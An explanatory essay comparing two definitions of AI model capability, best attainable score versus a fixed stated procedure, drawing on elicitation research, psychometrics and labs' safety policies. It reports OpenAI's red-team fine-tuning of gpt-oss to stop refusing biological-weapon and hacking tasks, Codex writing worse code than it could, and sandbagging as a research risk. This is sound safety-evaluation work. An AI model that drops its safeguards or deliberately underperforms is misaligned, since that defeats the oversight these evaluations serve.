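# Defining an AI model's capability by the best attainable performance or by performance under a fixed procedure

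## The model, the procedure and the score

An AI model's capability is what it can do, such as add two-digit numbers, pass a bar exam or find a flaw in software. Developers, customers and governments estimate it by giving the model tasks and scoring the output. But the same trained model gets different scores depending on the procedure, which includes how testers word the question, how many attempts they allow, what tools they connect and whether they train the model a little further. Some researchers therefore define capability as the best score the model could get under any such procedure. Others define it as the score under one procedure, stated in advance. A middle position is to define it as the best score under a restricted set of procedures.

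The two definitions can give very different answers, as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows. The player must move a stack of n disks to the last of three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked several language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write out the full list of moves. They took 25 samples per puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Accuracy fell to zero on the larger puzzles. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models a 15-disk puzzle and asked for a short Lua program that prints the solution. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but from too few trials for firm statistics.

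Which result shows what Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do? A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, and at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, the full list would be about five times the token limit, so the model could not have written it out. But Lawsen concedes that most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed before nine disks, where the list fits easily, and suggests only that models cut long answers short. A sceptic could also argue that asking for a program changed the task and not just the prompt, because a computer then works out the moves and the recursive method is a standard programming exercise. Resolving the disagreement requires specifying what counts as the model, what counts as the task, and what belongs to neither.

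### What a procedure changes or supplies

A language model is at bottom a mathematical function. Its architecture is the arrangement of the calculations, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in them, which training has set. Given a list of tokens, the function returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, and that is all it returns. To get text out of it, somebody has to add a tokenizer, which cuts written input into tokens, and a sampling rule, which picks the next token from the scores. A common rule turns the scores z into probabilities,

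pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

and draws a token at random. The number τ is the temperature. Near zero, the draw almost always yields the top-scoring token; at higher values unlikely tokens turn up more often. The software adds the chosen token to the input and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Since the draw is random, a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and testers who allow several attempts give it several draws. They then need some way of recognising the good one.

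The sampling rule is one part of the elicitation procedure, which is everything testers do to get a performance from the model. Another part is the prompt, the text that the model receives. Changing the prompt does not change the weights, and it may affect only the form of the answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the American law school admission test, compared a bare request for the answer with an instruction to reply with only one letter. It cites earlier work in which small changes of wording shifted accuracy by several percentage points. Prompts can also give the model more material to work with. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, and chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps, which then become part of its own input.

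A harness is software that manages a model's memory, tools and successive calls, and it can do much of the work in a task. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments of *LEAD* (2026), one method shows the model only the current position and asks for the next move and the resulting position. The harness discards the history, so earlier mistakes do not accumulate in the input. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also splits the puzzle into single steps. Its harness calls the model repeatedly on each step until one answer leads by a set number of votes, and discards responses that show signs of being unreliable. With this harness, the model solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without an error.

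This helps because small error rates compound over long outputs. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and nothing corrects its errors, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, that is about 37 percent, as Lawsen calculates. Voting raises p at every step, and when T is large, even a small increase in p can raise pᵀ substantially. However, the designers of the harness divided the task into steps themselves, which Shojaee and colleagues had left to the models.

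Fine-tuning is further training, and it is the only one of these methods that changes the model's weights. It can be done with very little data. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied how people judge answers with a language model's help. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 72 records of how the study's two best performers did their research, to try to improve the model's judgments.

### Notation and an invented example

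Write S(M, e, T) for the score of model M under elicitation procedure e on task T, where T includes the rule for marking answers. If e₀ is a procedure that the testers state in advance, then S(M, e₀, T) is the model's fixed-procedure performance. For a whole class E of procedures, define the model's in-principle reach as

R(M, E, T) = max S(M, e, T), taken over every e in E,

whether or not anyone has found the procedure that attains the maximum. (For an infinite class, read "least upper bound".) The elicitation gap is the best score that deliberate effort has found, minus the score under the standard procedure.

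Suppose testers give a model 200 programming problems and count a problem as solved when the model's program passes a set of hidden tests. They try three procedures.

| Procedure | What the testers do | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| e₀ | Ask plainly, one attempt | 31% |
| e₁ | Put three solved examples in the prompt, one attempt | 46% |
| e₂ | As e₁, with a harness in which the model runs its program and may correct it ten times | 64% |

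With e₀ as the standard, fixed-procedure performance is 31 percent and the elicitation gap is 33 points. The reach, R, would be 64 percent if E contained only these three procedures, but E is meant to be a much larger class. Suppose E is every prompt and harness that costs less than five dollars a problem, and that all three procedures qualify. The best score among the three cannot exceed the best score in all of E, so R is at least 64 percent, and the table does not show how much higher it may be. If another team later finds a procedure e₃ in E that scores 75 percent, the elicitation gap grows to 44 points, while fixed-procedure performance stays at 31 percent. The reach does not change either, because e₃ was always in E, but it is now known to be at least 75 percent.

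Even the lower bound is uncertain, because a measured score is an estimate. On 200 problems, a score of 64 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If testers try fifty prompts and report the best score, that score is partly due to luck, so they should test that prompt again on new problems before relying on the result.

Research mathematics has real examples of both quantities. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with first eliciting a solution to one of Epoch AI's open problems from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Until then, the best score found on that problem was zero. Epoch AI then gave models the problem in its own harness, and three of them, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve it at least some of the time.

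*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures fixed-procedure performance instead. The benchmark has 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and every model works alone with a budget of $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 3 percent. According to Epoch AI (2026), the official runs allow one attempt and 72 hours, and the organisation lists solutions from its other attempts separately. This is good practice, because a solution from outside the official runs raises the known lower bound on what a model can do but does not change its official score.

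### Where the model ends and the procedure begins

The notation separates M from e, but commercial products blur the line between them. A chatbot, for example, comes with a hidden opening prompt, input and output filters, and perhaps a search tool that the user never sees at work. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model narrowly, as the function alone, with its architecture and parameters. They treat the tokenizer, sampling rule, filters and prompts as background conditions, comparable to the lighting in the room where an expert inspects a vase. One reason to treat the tokenizer as separate, even though a model trains with the same one throughout, is that evaluators sometimes swap it and have obtained better scores on abstract reasoning puzzles that way.

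This choice follows a general rule that Harding and Sharadin call the fixed point perspective. To the extent that evaluators hold a feature fixed across all their evaluations, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin regard what counts as part of the model as largely a matter of convention. A laboratory that can vary everything except the weights should count only the weights and architecture as M. A customer who can change only the wording of a request may also include the filter and the hidden prompt. When a harness chains many calls together in complex ways, Harding and Sharadin would call the resulting system a new model.

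*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to record-keeping by having evaluators note the system's "identity conditions" (architecture, parameters, version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant) separately from its "operational context" (means of access, temperature, tools, budget, hardware).

Moving the line between model and procedure can change a model's reach, but it doesn't change any single score. A model M in a harness h with a prompt p gets the same result whether h counts as part of the model or part of the procedure. But if h belongs to the model, the maximum is taken over prompts only, so it can be no higher than the maximum over prompts and harnesses together. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still report different reaches for what they both call GPT-6 Astra. Below, M is the weights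 and architecture, and everything else, including further training, falls under e. Including further training in e is contentious, because Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a second model, whose success is at most indirect evidence about the original.

### Competence and performance

Much of the argument uses a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. One of his examples is a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most people struggle to follow it because of the limits of their memory, even though the rules of English apply to it exactly as they do to easier sentences.

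Psychologists distinguish performance from competence when they compare minds, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges the same care with machines. Babies who drop their toys may know about gravity but lack motor control, since they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. Accounting for limits on performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky, who still failed to acquire its syntax.

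Researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) would treat the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text as its competence, and what it writes when prompted as its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that fits this view. A base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. Harding and Sharadin make the broader claim that when a better prompt or sampling rule raises a score, the method of elicitation has changed but the capability has not. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same prompting methods as having changed what models can do, so the two works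 agree about the scores but disagree about what to call a change in capability.

Performance can be equated with the fixed-procedure score without much harm, but competence is not the same as reach. Competence is a state of the system that explains its successes, whereas reach is a maximum of scores, which outside help can inflate. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with two students: one cheats and passes without competence, and the other knows the material but fails from anxiety. Chomsky also doubted that anyone would find an operational test for grammaticalness, and he judged proposed tests against the intuitions of native speakers. There is no such independent standard for language models, which is one reason why definitions in terms of scores are appealing.

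### Who needs an answer

People choosing a model need its score under the procedure they will use. A top score achieved with someone else's prompt may not carry over. *Beyond Leaderboards* found that one rewritten description moved results in opposite directions across three deployments. People choosing a model also need to know how well it handles wordings they did not plan for. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures this as accessibility, the share of equivalent wordings of a question that a model answers correctly, and finds that models nearly tied on a single wording can differ in reliability.

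To compare models, Adamczewski and Bloom give them all the same problems and the same budget. Harding and Sharadin object to identical conditions as a general rule, because a prompt may hamper one model more than another. They would compare models by testing each under the conditions in which it does best.

For people judging danger, the main concern is a user with the time, money and motive to look for a procedure that the testers never tried. A low score under e₀ is little evidence of what such a user could obtain. Harding and Sharadin allow that, for some harmful acts, a single set of conditions in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

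## The case for defining capability by the best any procedure can reach

The standard philosophical account of the word "can" goes back to work by David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer in the 1970s. Roughly, a person can do something if she does it in at least some of the circumstances that matter in the conversation. Harding and Sharadin apply this account to machine learning. On what they call the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it does the task reliably across the range of relevant questions. They think most people who build and test models already use "can" this way. They do not accept the analysis as it stands, because a model can also give right answers by coincidence.

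In the notation introduced above, M can do T if some procedure e in E gives

S(M, e, T) ≥ r,

where r is the success rate that counts as reliable. The definition turns reach into a yes-or-no verdict. In the invented programming test, where the best procedure scored 64 percent, the model can do the task if r is 60 percent (sampling error aside), whatever it scored when asked plainly. If r is 80 percent, the scores leave the question open.

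The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any answer a real language model produces by chance, so if one success were enough, it would have all the same abilities.

The testing conditions must also be the same for every question. If testers could choose a new prompt for each addition problem, they could write the answer into the prompt, and any model that can copy would count as able to add. Using a single template for all the problems prevents this. However, an elaborate harness could still do the addition itself, which leads to the objection that the definition is trivial.

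### Latent ability in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, arrived at a similar definition for a practical reason. They were studying Codex, a family of OpenAI models that write computer programs, and wanted to know whether a model that wrote bad code could have written better code. To find out, they needed a standard for what the model could do that did not depend on the code it had just written.

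They count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. They give two conditions, either of which is enough to establish this. The first is that somebody can make the model perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, by "model surgery" (altering the network directly), or by some other technique that draws on latent abilities without adding new ones. The second is that the model is capable of another task that it could not do without performing this one.

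Chen and colleagues are more permissive about fine-tuning than Harding and Sharadin, who regard a fine-tuned model as a different model. But their definition requires someone to judge whether a given round of fine-tuning drew on an ability or added one, and the only test it gives is that the amount of data be small.

The indirect condition is risky in another way, because testers can be wrong about what a task requires. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early Google language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Later work found that much of its success came from simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. Anyone who had concluded from its high scores that it could draw inferences would have been mistaken.

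Chen and colleagues applied their definition in an experiment with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of the problems. Then they had Codex models solve 158 problems, with either three correct or three wrong solutions to other problems in the prompt. The models wrote worse code when the prompt contained wrong solutions, and the difference grew with model size. Instructing the models to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

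Chen and colleagues conclude from the better scores that the models were capable of better code than they wrote after the buggy examples. They also call the models misaligned, since the user would want the better code. Calling a model misaligned also requires that it be capable of telling when the user wants correct code. Chen and colleagues assume that somebody could easily fine-tune the model to recognise the instruction, but they did not run that fine-tuning in the experiment. The view is awkward in practice because, once capability includes whatever light training would bring out, it is tempting to credit a model with the result of training that nobody has done.

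The paper also considers another explanation: the buggy examples may have been so unlike the training data that the model could not write good code after seeing them. It judges this unlikely, because the code that Codex learned from contains plenty of similar bugs. Still, this possibility shows that the conclusion depends on how the task is defined. The experiment gives good evidence that the models could write better programs, but weaker evidence that they could do so after reading buggy ones, which is a different task.

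### Why failure under one procedure proves little

The simplest argument for the orthodox view is that abilities do not change with the conditions of a test. A model still has an ability when a tester words the question badly, just as Harding and Sharadin's vase expert still has his skill when someone dims the lights.

Refusals show more clearly than clumsy wording does that a fixed procedure can understate capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. One test asked long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, on which human experts score about 20 percent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew about biology. OpenAI then trained a version to comply and to do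 better in biology, and that version scored above the experts. Some of the gain came from the new biology training, so the two scores do not measure quite the same thing.

A second argument is that many people keep searching for new procedures after a model is released, so for someone worried about the worst user, the maximum performance is a better guide than the average. Suppose that each of 300 groups has, independently, a 1 percent chance of finding a procedure that gets a model to do something dangerous. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, even though a typical group would almost certainly report that the model can't do it. Real groups are not independent, but they can copy each other, and a prompt or a set of modified weights spreads easily once somebody posts it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions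 of many open models.

The third argument is that old weights have kept yielding new results. Barreto and Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematical problem without retraining it. If capability were defined as the best score so far, the model would have gained an ability that day even though its weights had not changed. On the orthodox view, the model had the ability all along, and Barreto and Price discovered it.

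Such discoveries are common enough that safety testers plan for them. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. This general figure doesn't show how much any particular model's performance could still improve. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the company planned from October 2024 to carry out a new assessment after every six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", even if it had not scaled up training much.

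These improvements alone don't show that the orthodox view is right, though. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, but unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. If a tester connects a web browser and the score rises, someone who defines capability by a fixed procedure can say that the tester built a more capable system. The orthodox view is more convincing than the fixed-procedure view when the intervention is slight, such as rewording a question, but it loses that advantage as the procedure supplies more of what the task needs.

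### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues made an unusually direct attempt to measure the best any procedure can reach. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers asked how dangerous a skilled adversary could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They object that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is little guide to what an attacker could do by retraining it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accordingly proposes that tests of an open release cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

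Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers acted as the adversary themselves, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

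They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. They trained another for computer security on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and saved them for the final test.

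The researchers assessed the modified gpt-oss against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Under this policy, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both domains, so the researchers used o3 as a comparison. In biology, they also compared the modified gpt-oss with three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

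The training helped substantially in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and trailed it on the others. On a set of tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that weakness.

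The training did little to improve performance in computer security. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its scores by removing refusals. The browser also helped little, because even after training the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases.

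The researchers then tried other methods on the security tasks. They trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and, in a separate experiment, had it propose several actions at each step and choose among them. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once. They note that an attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

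OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even with this training, and the company released the model. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were small and left out important skills, their harnesses were simple, and an adversary might restore some of the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, did no better on the biology tests, which is some evidence that restoring the documents would not easily improve performance.

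The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so they compared something near the worst case for gpt-oss with more ordinary scores for the others. This may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to other open models, which is a safe error when judging whether a release adds to the danger. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because both models' scores are only lower bounds on what they can do, and the model with the lower score could still have the higher maximum. The conclusion therefore depends on how thorough the search was, and the repeated failure of different methods to raise the security scores is better evidence than the comparison with o3.

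### What safety policies ask for

The AI Security Institute comes close to stating the aim of the orthodox view when it calls for evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Under its protocol, researchers should choose a proper baseline, fix gross failures in how the model uses its tools, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. But the institute also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different skills and resources could get from a model, and what a novice could get may be far below the upper limit.

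OpenAI adopted the current approach of its Preparedness Framework in an April 2025 update. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that update, the company regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound, which is also the orthodox view of what a test can show. This is a rule for interpreting results and does not specify how hard testers should search. The same commentary describes plans for cheap, scalable tests and for less frequent, more rigorous "deep dives". The *Preparedness Framework* itself lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a research category, meaning an area of possible severe risk for which OpenAI is still developing its elicitation techniques. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds in August 2026, when it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*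 that its Astra model might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has replaced its policy's numerical requirement for elicitation with a general duty. According to the changelog, the original 2023 version specified that testers use 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold, partly because predefined tests may miss emerging risks. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective July 2026, it promises to put "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk" but sets no minimum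 amount of elicitation.

Anthropic also words its thresholds in terms of what people could achieve with a model. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns what a well-resourced team *could* accomplish, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A low score under a standard prompt would therefore not show that a model falls below this threshold. But the threshold is narrower than the orthodox definition because it excludes procedures that require a richer or more expert team.

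These policies are voluntary, but some of the same practices now matter for legal compliance. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules, including by requesting information and access to models. A regulator with access can test a model using its own procedures instead of relying on the score obtained with the developer's prompts. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California's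 law on frontier AI.

### Whether anyone can check a maximum

The obvious objection to the standard definition is that no experiment can refute a claim that a model has an ability. One reliable success proves the claim, but however many procedures fail, an untried one might work. This looks like a serious fault if the purpose of a definition is to support measurement.

Defenders can reply that the objection confuses what makes a claim true with how people find out whether it is true. An oil company doesn't know exactly how much oil lies under a field, and the amount it has pumped is only a lower bound. The field still holds a definite amount, and the company can narrow its estimate by drilling more wells and studying the rock. Similarly, a model's weights are fixed, so there is a fact about whether a given procedure would succeed with them, or how often it would succeed if it involves random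 sampling. There is then also a fact about whether at least one procedure in a class would succeed, even if nobody has tried them all.

Researchers can gather evidence about the best score a model can reach. If several different methods stop at about the same score, as they did on the security tasks in OpenAI's study, a much higher maximum becomes less likely. Knowing why a model fails also helps. Wallace and colleagues found that their model often misjudged how long its tools would run, abandoned promising approaches or guessed too early. They interpreted these as weaknesses of general ability that training on security tasks would not fix. But a harness that managed the time limits might remove some of these weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's capability partly because their harnesses were simple.

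The distance between the best score found and the best score possible remains uncertain. Anthropic's original policy tried to allow for such uncertainty by requiring a sixfold safety buffer between a model and a threshold. The company dropped the buffer in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine its proper size. It instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance on the same tasks.

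The reply to the objection is therefore logically sound, but how much it helps depends on the class of procedures. Hardly anyone could gather useful evidence about every procedure possible in principle. It is much easier to learn what a team with a few million dollars could do, because a company can assemble such a team and let it try.

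## The case for defining capability by performance under a stated procedure

A company that lets an expert team search for a model's best score may learn a lot about the model, but outsiders have trouble using the result. They can't repeat the search without similar people and money, and they can't tell how much of the score to credit to the team. Capability can instead be defined as the score under one procedure that the testers state in advance. In the invented programming test, the model's capability would be solving 31 percent of the problems when given a plain request and one attempt. Strict proponents of this view would add that there is no further fact about what the model can "really" do, only other scores under other procedures.

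Official fuel-economy figures for cars work in a similar way. Every car goes through the same test cycle, and people don't take the result for the best mileage an expert driver could achieve. Any laboratory with the right equipment can check the figure, and buyers can compare two cars without having to account for differences between drivers.

Best-effort scores don't allow such comparisons unless the effort was equal. Suppose a rival model solves 45 percent of the same programming problems on a plain request. If somebody builds the harness that takes the first model from 31 to 64 percent, and nobody builds one for the rival, a table of best scores will put the first model 19 points ahead. That table partly measures how much work people put into each model, as did OpenAI's comparison of its specially trained gpt-oss with other open models. Even if each model has a definite maximum, nobody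 can observe it directly, so the comparison has to rely on measurements.

A stated procedure can also predict how a model will do at work, if the procedure resembles that work. A law firm that will ask each question once and give the model no tools should test it the same way. If the firm's staff will vary the wording, it should also measure accessibility.

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) describe two outlooks that fit this approach. Some researchers want benchmarks to be simple, standard tools for improving models quickly, and accept some vagueness about what the scores measure. Others mainly want scores to predict outcomes such as safety incidents and user satisfaction. Neither group needs to know the best score a model could reach.

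### True scores and random error

The usual way of interpreting test scores comes from psychology. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a score as

φ = θ + ε,

where φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The error has a mean of zero and no correlation with the true score. A pupil may sleep badly before one exam and guess luckily in the next, but over many equivalent exams these accidents cancel out, and the average approaches θ. For a single question i, the equation becomes φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ, and overall capability is the average of the θᵢ. Every question counts equally.

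Jo and Wilson argue that nearly everyone who reports an average score on an AI benchmark assumes this theory without saying so. They find the assumption fairly reasonable for people but not for language models, whose scores also shift systematically. They propose a more realistic equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here, s is the effect of the question's wording and layout, r is the effect of settings such as temperature, and g is the effect of context, such as a hidden opening prompt. The dots stand for other influences.

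Repeating a test averages out random error but leaves these shifts in place. Suppose a model's true score is 70 percent and the wording of a benchmark lowers it by 8 points. If testers run the benchmark a thousand times, the average will be about 62 percent, and the narrow error bars will make the wrong figure look reliable. Adding questions doesn't help if the same people write them in the same style. Jo and Wilson point out that benchmark designers collect many questions but usually only one wording of each, and that the same people or the same process produces those wordings. The shifts therefore may not cancel out across questions.

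This criticism does not apply to the strict version of the fixed-procedure view. If the wording is part of the procedure, then 62 percent is the true score, and the remaining error averages zero. However, the score then describes the model only under that wording, and people rarely read benchmark scores so narrowly. Problems arise when testers use one wording and draw a conclusion about the task in general.

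To justify a general conclusion, Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average to zero across all the natural ways of asking a question. Capability is then the average score across natural wordings, which differs from both definitions discussed so far. If a model's scores on twenty wordings range from 50 to 75 percent and average 62, its capability is about 62 percent under this definition. On the orthodox analysis, its reach is at least 75 percent, ignoring sampling error.

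Testers can't calculate the average exactly, because nobody knows the full range of natural wordings or how common each one is. They can only write or generate a sample. Jo and Wilson show that averaging over the sample reduces the bias if the sample is closer to natural usage than the original wording was. Adding more rewordings doesn't remove any bias in the sample.

### When equal accuracy means unequal ability

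Item response theory drops the assumption that all questions count equally. In a simple version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is now the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. Many adaptive exams use this theory to choose each question in light of the previous answers, which lets them estimate ability from fewer questions.

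Suppose a model gets 70 percent right on each of two tests. Every question has a = 1, and the difficulty b is 1 for all questions on one test and −1 for all questions on the other. A 70 percent chance of success requires θ − b = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same accuracy therefore gives an estimated ability θ of 1.85 on the harder test and −0.15 on the easier one.

Jo and Wilson found a case like this in their own data. A Qwen model was as accurate at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category as it was at picking the sarcastic sentence out of two. Under item response theory, its estimated ability was lower at sarcasm because the word questions were harder. But Jo and Wilson's method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counts as hard if the models tested tend to miss it, and a different group of models could change the estimates. In most cases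 the two theories ranked the models in the same order.

Theories that divide ability into separate skills leave even more to the evaluator's judgment. In one analysis, Jo and Wilson assumed that recommending a similar film required social reasoning. The models did poorly at this task, so their estimated social reasoning was low. In another analysis, Jo and Wilson added world knowledge as a separate skill that also affected the film task, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers were the same. A stated procedure therefore fixes the score, but evaluators still have to justify their claims about what it measures.

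### Testing the effect of wording

To find out how much wording matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters. They used eight tasks, such as deciding which of two words comes first in the alphabet and judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings at random from about 150 that other researchers had prepared for the task, and shuffled the order of any multiple-choice options. Jo and Wilson then compared the average score across these versions with the score from 20 attempts at the original wording.

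The original wording gave scores up to 15 points above or below the average. The direction varied between models even on the same task. On a test of rhyming words, the original wording understated the performance of a Llama model and overstated that of the largest Qwen and Gemma models. On questions about causation, it ranked a smaller model above a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families. Averaging over the rewordings reversed both rankings, giving the order Jo and Wilson had expected from the models' sizes. That task had only 146 questions, so chance may have contributed to the reversals. Even so, a fixed wording can evidently distort comparisons between models, which are supposed to be its main advantage.

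Some of the measured effect may have come from rewordings that changed the question. Human annotators had checked them all, but one that Jo and Wilson print has two right answers, unless it is a misprint. The original question was whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", and the reworded version replaces "beer" with "bear".

Jo and Wilson also ran a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, using five rewordings of each question. Scores shifted by up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA's hard science questions. Both models were well behind the leading ones when the paper appeared, so the trial does not show how sensitive the newest models are to rewording.

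Jo and Wilson do not recommend one theory for every purpose. Instead, they propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators explain their choices under four headings:

- **Meaning of capability:** what a higher score should mean, such as better average performance or mastery of particular skills.
- **Task structure:** whether the questions draw on distinct skills, and which ones.
- **Systematic variation:** which influences the evaluators average over and which they hold fixed. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson averaged over wordings but allowed no extended reasoning and no choosing of the best among several attempts.
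- **Robustness:** whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories and, if not, why.

The card requires evaluators to list their settings and to defend a theory that connects the score to an ability. The framework by Carro and colleagues covers test conditions in greater detail, including who or what graded the answers and how the evaluators chose the grader. It also separates the quality that evaluators care about from the formula they use to score it. But it describes evaluation practice and doesn't require evaluators to defend such a theory. Researchers who see benchmarks as quick engineering tools may find the card's requirement excessive. Jo and Wilson reply that those researchers also make assumptions about which variation matters, and that other people often reuse the scores for purposes the designers never intended.

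### Whether a fixed procedure hides abilities

The main objection to the fixed-procedure view is that someone must choose the procedure, and an arbitrary choice can hide an ability. Giving every test-taker the same conditions does not solve this. Firestone describes an experiment in which people and image-recognition networks tried to identify objects from small patches of photographs. People did well until the patches shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed, whereas the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that human recognition relied on discrete features and that the networks' did not. But they had selected the patches by testing people. When another team selected patches by testing networks, the networks showed the same sudden collapse.

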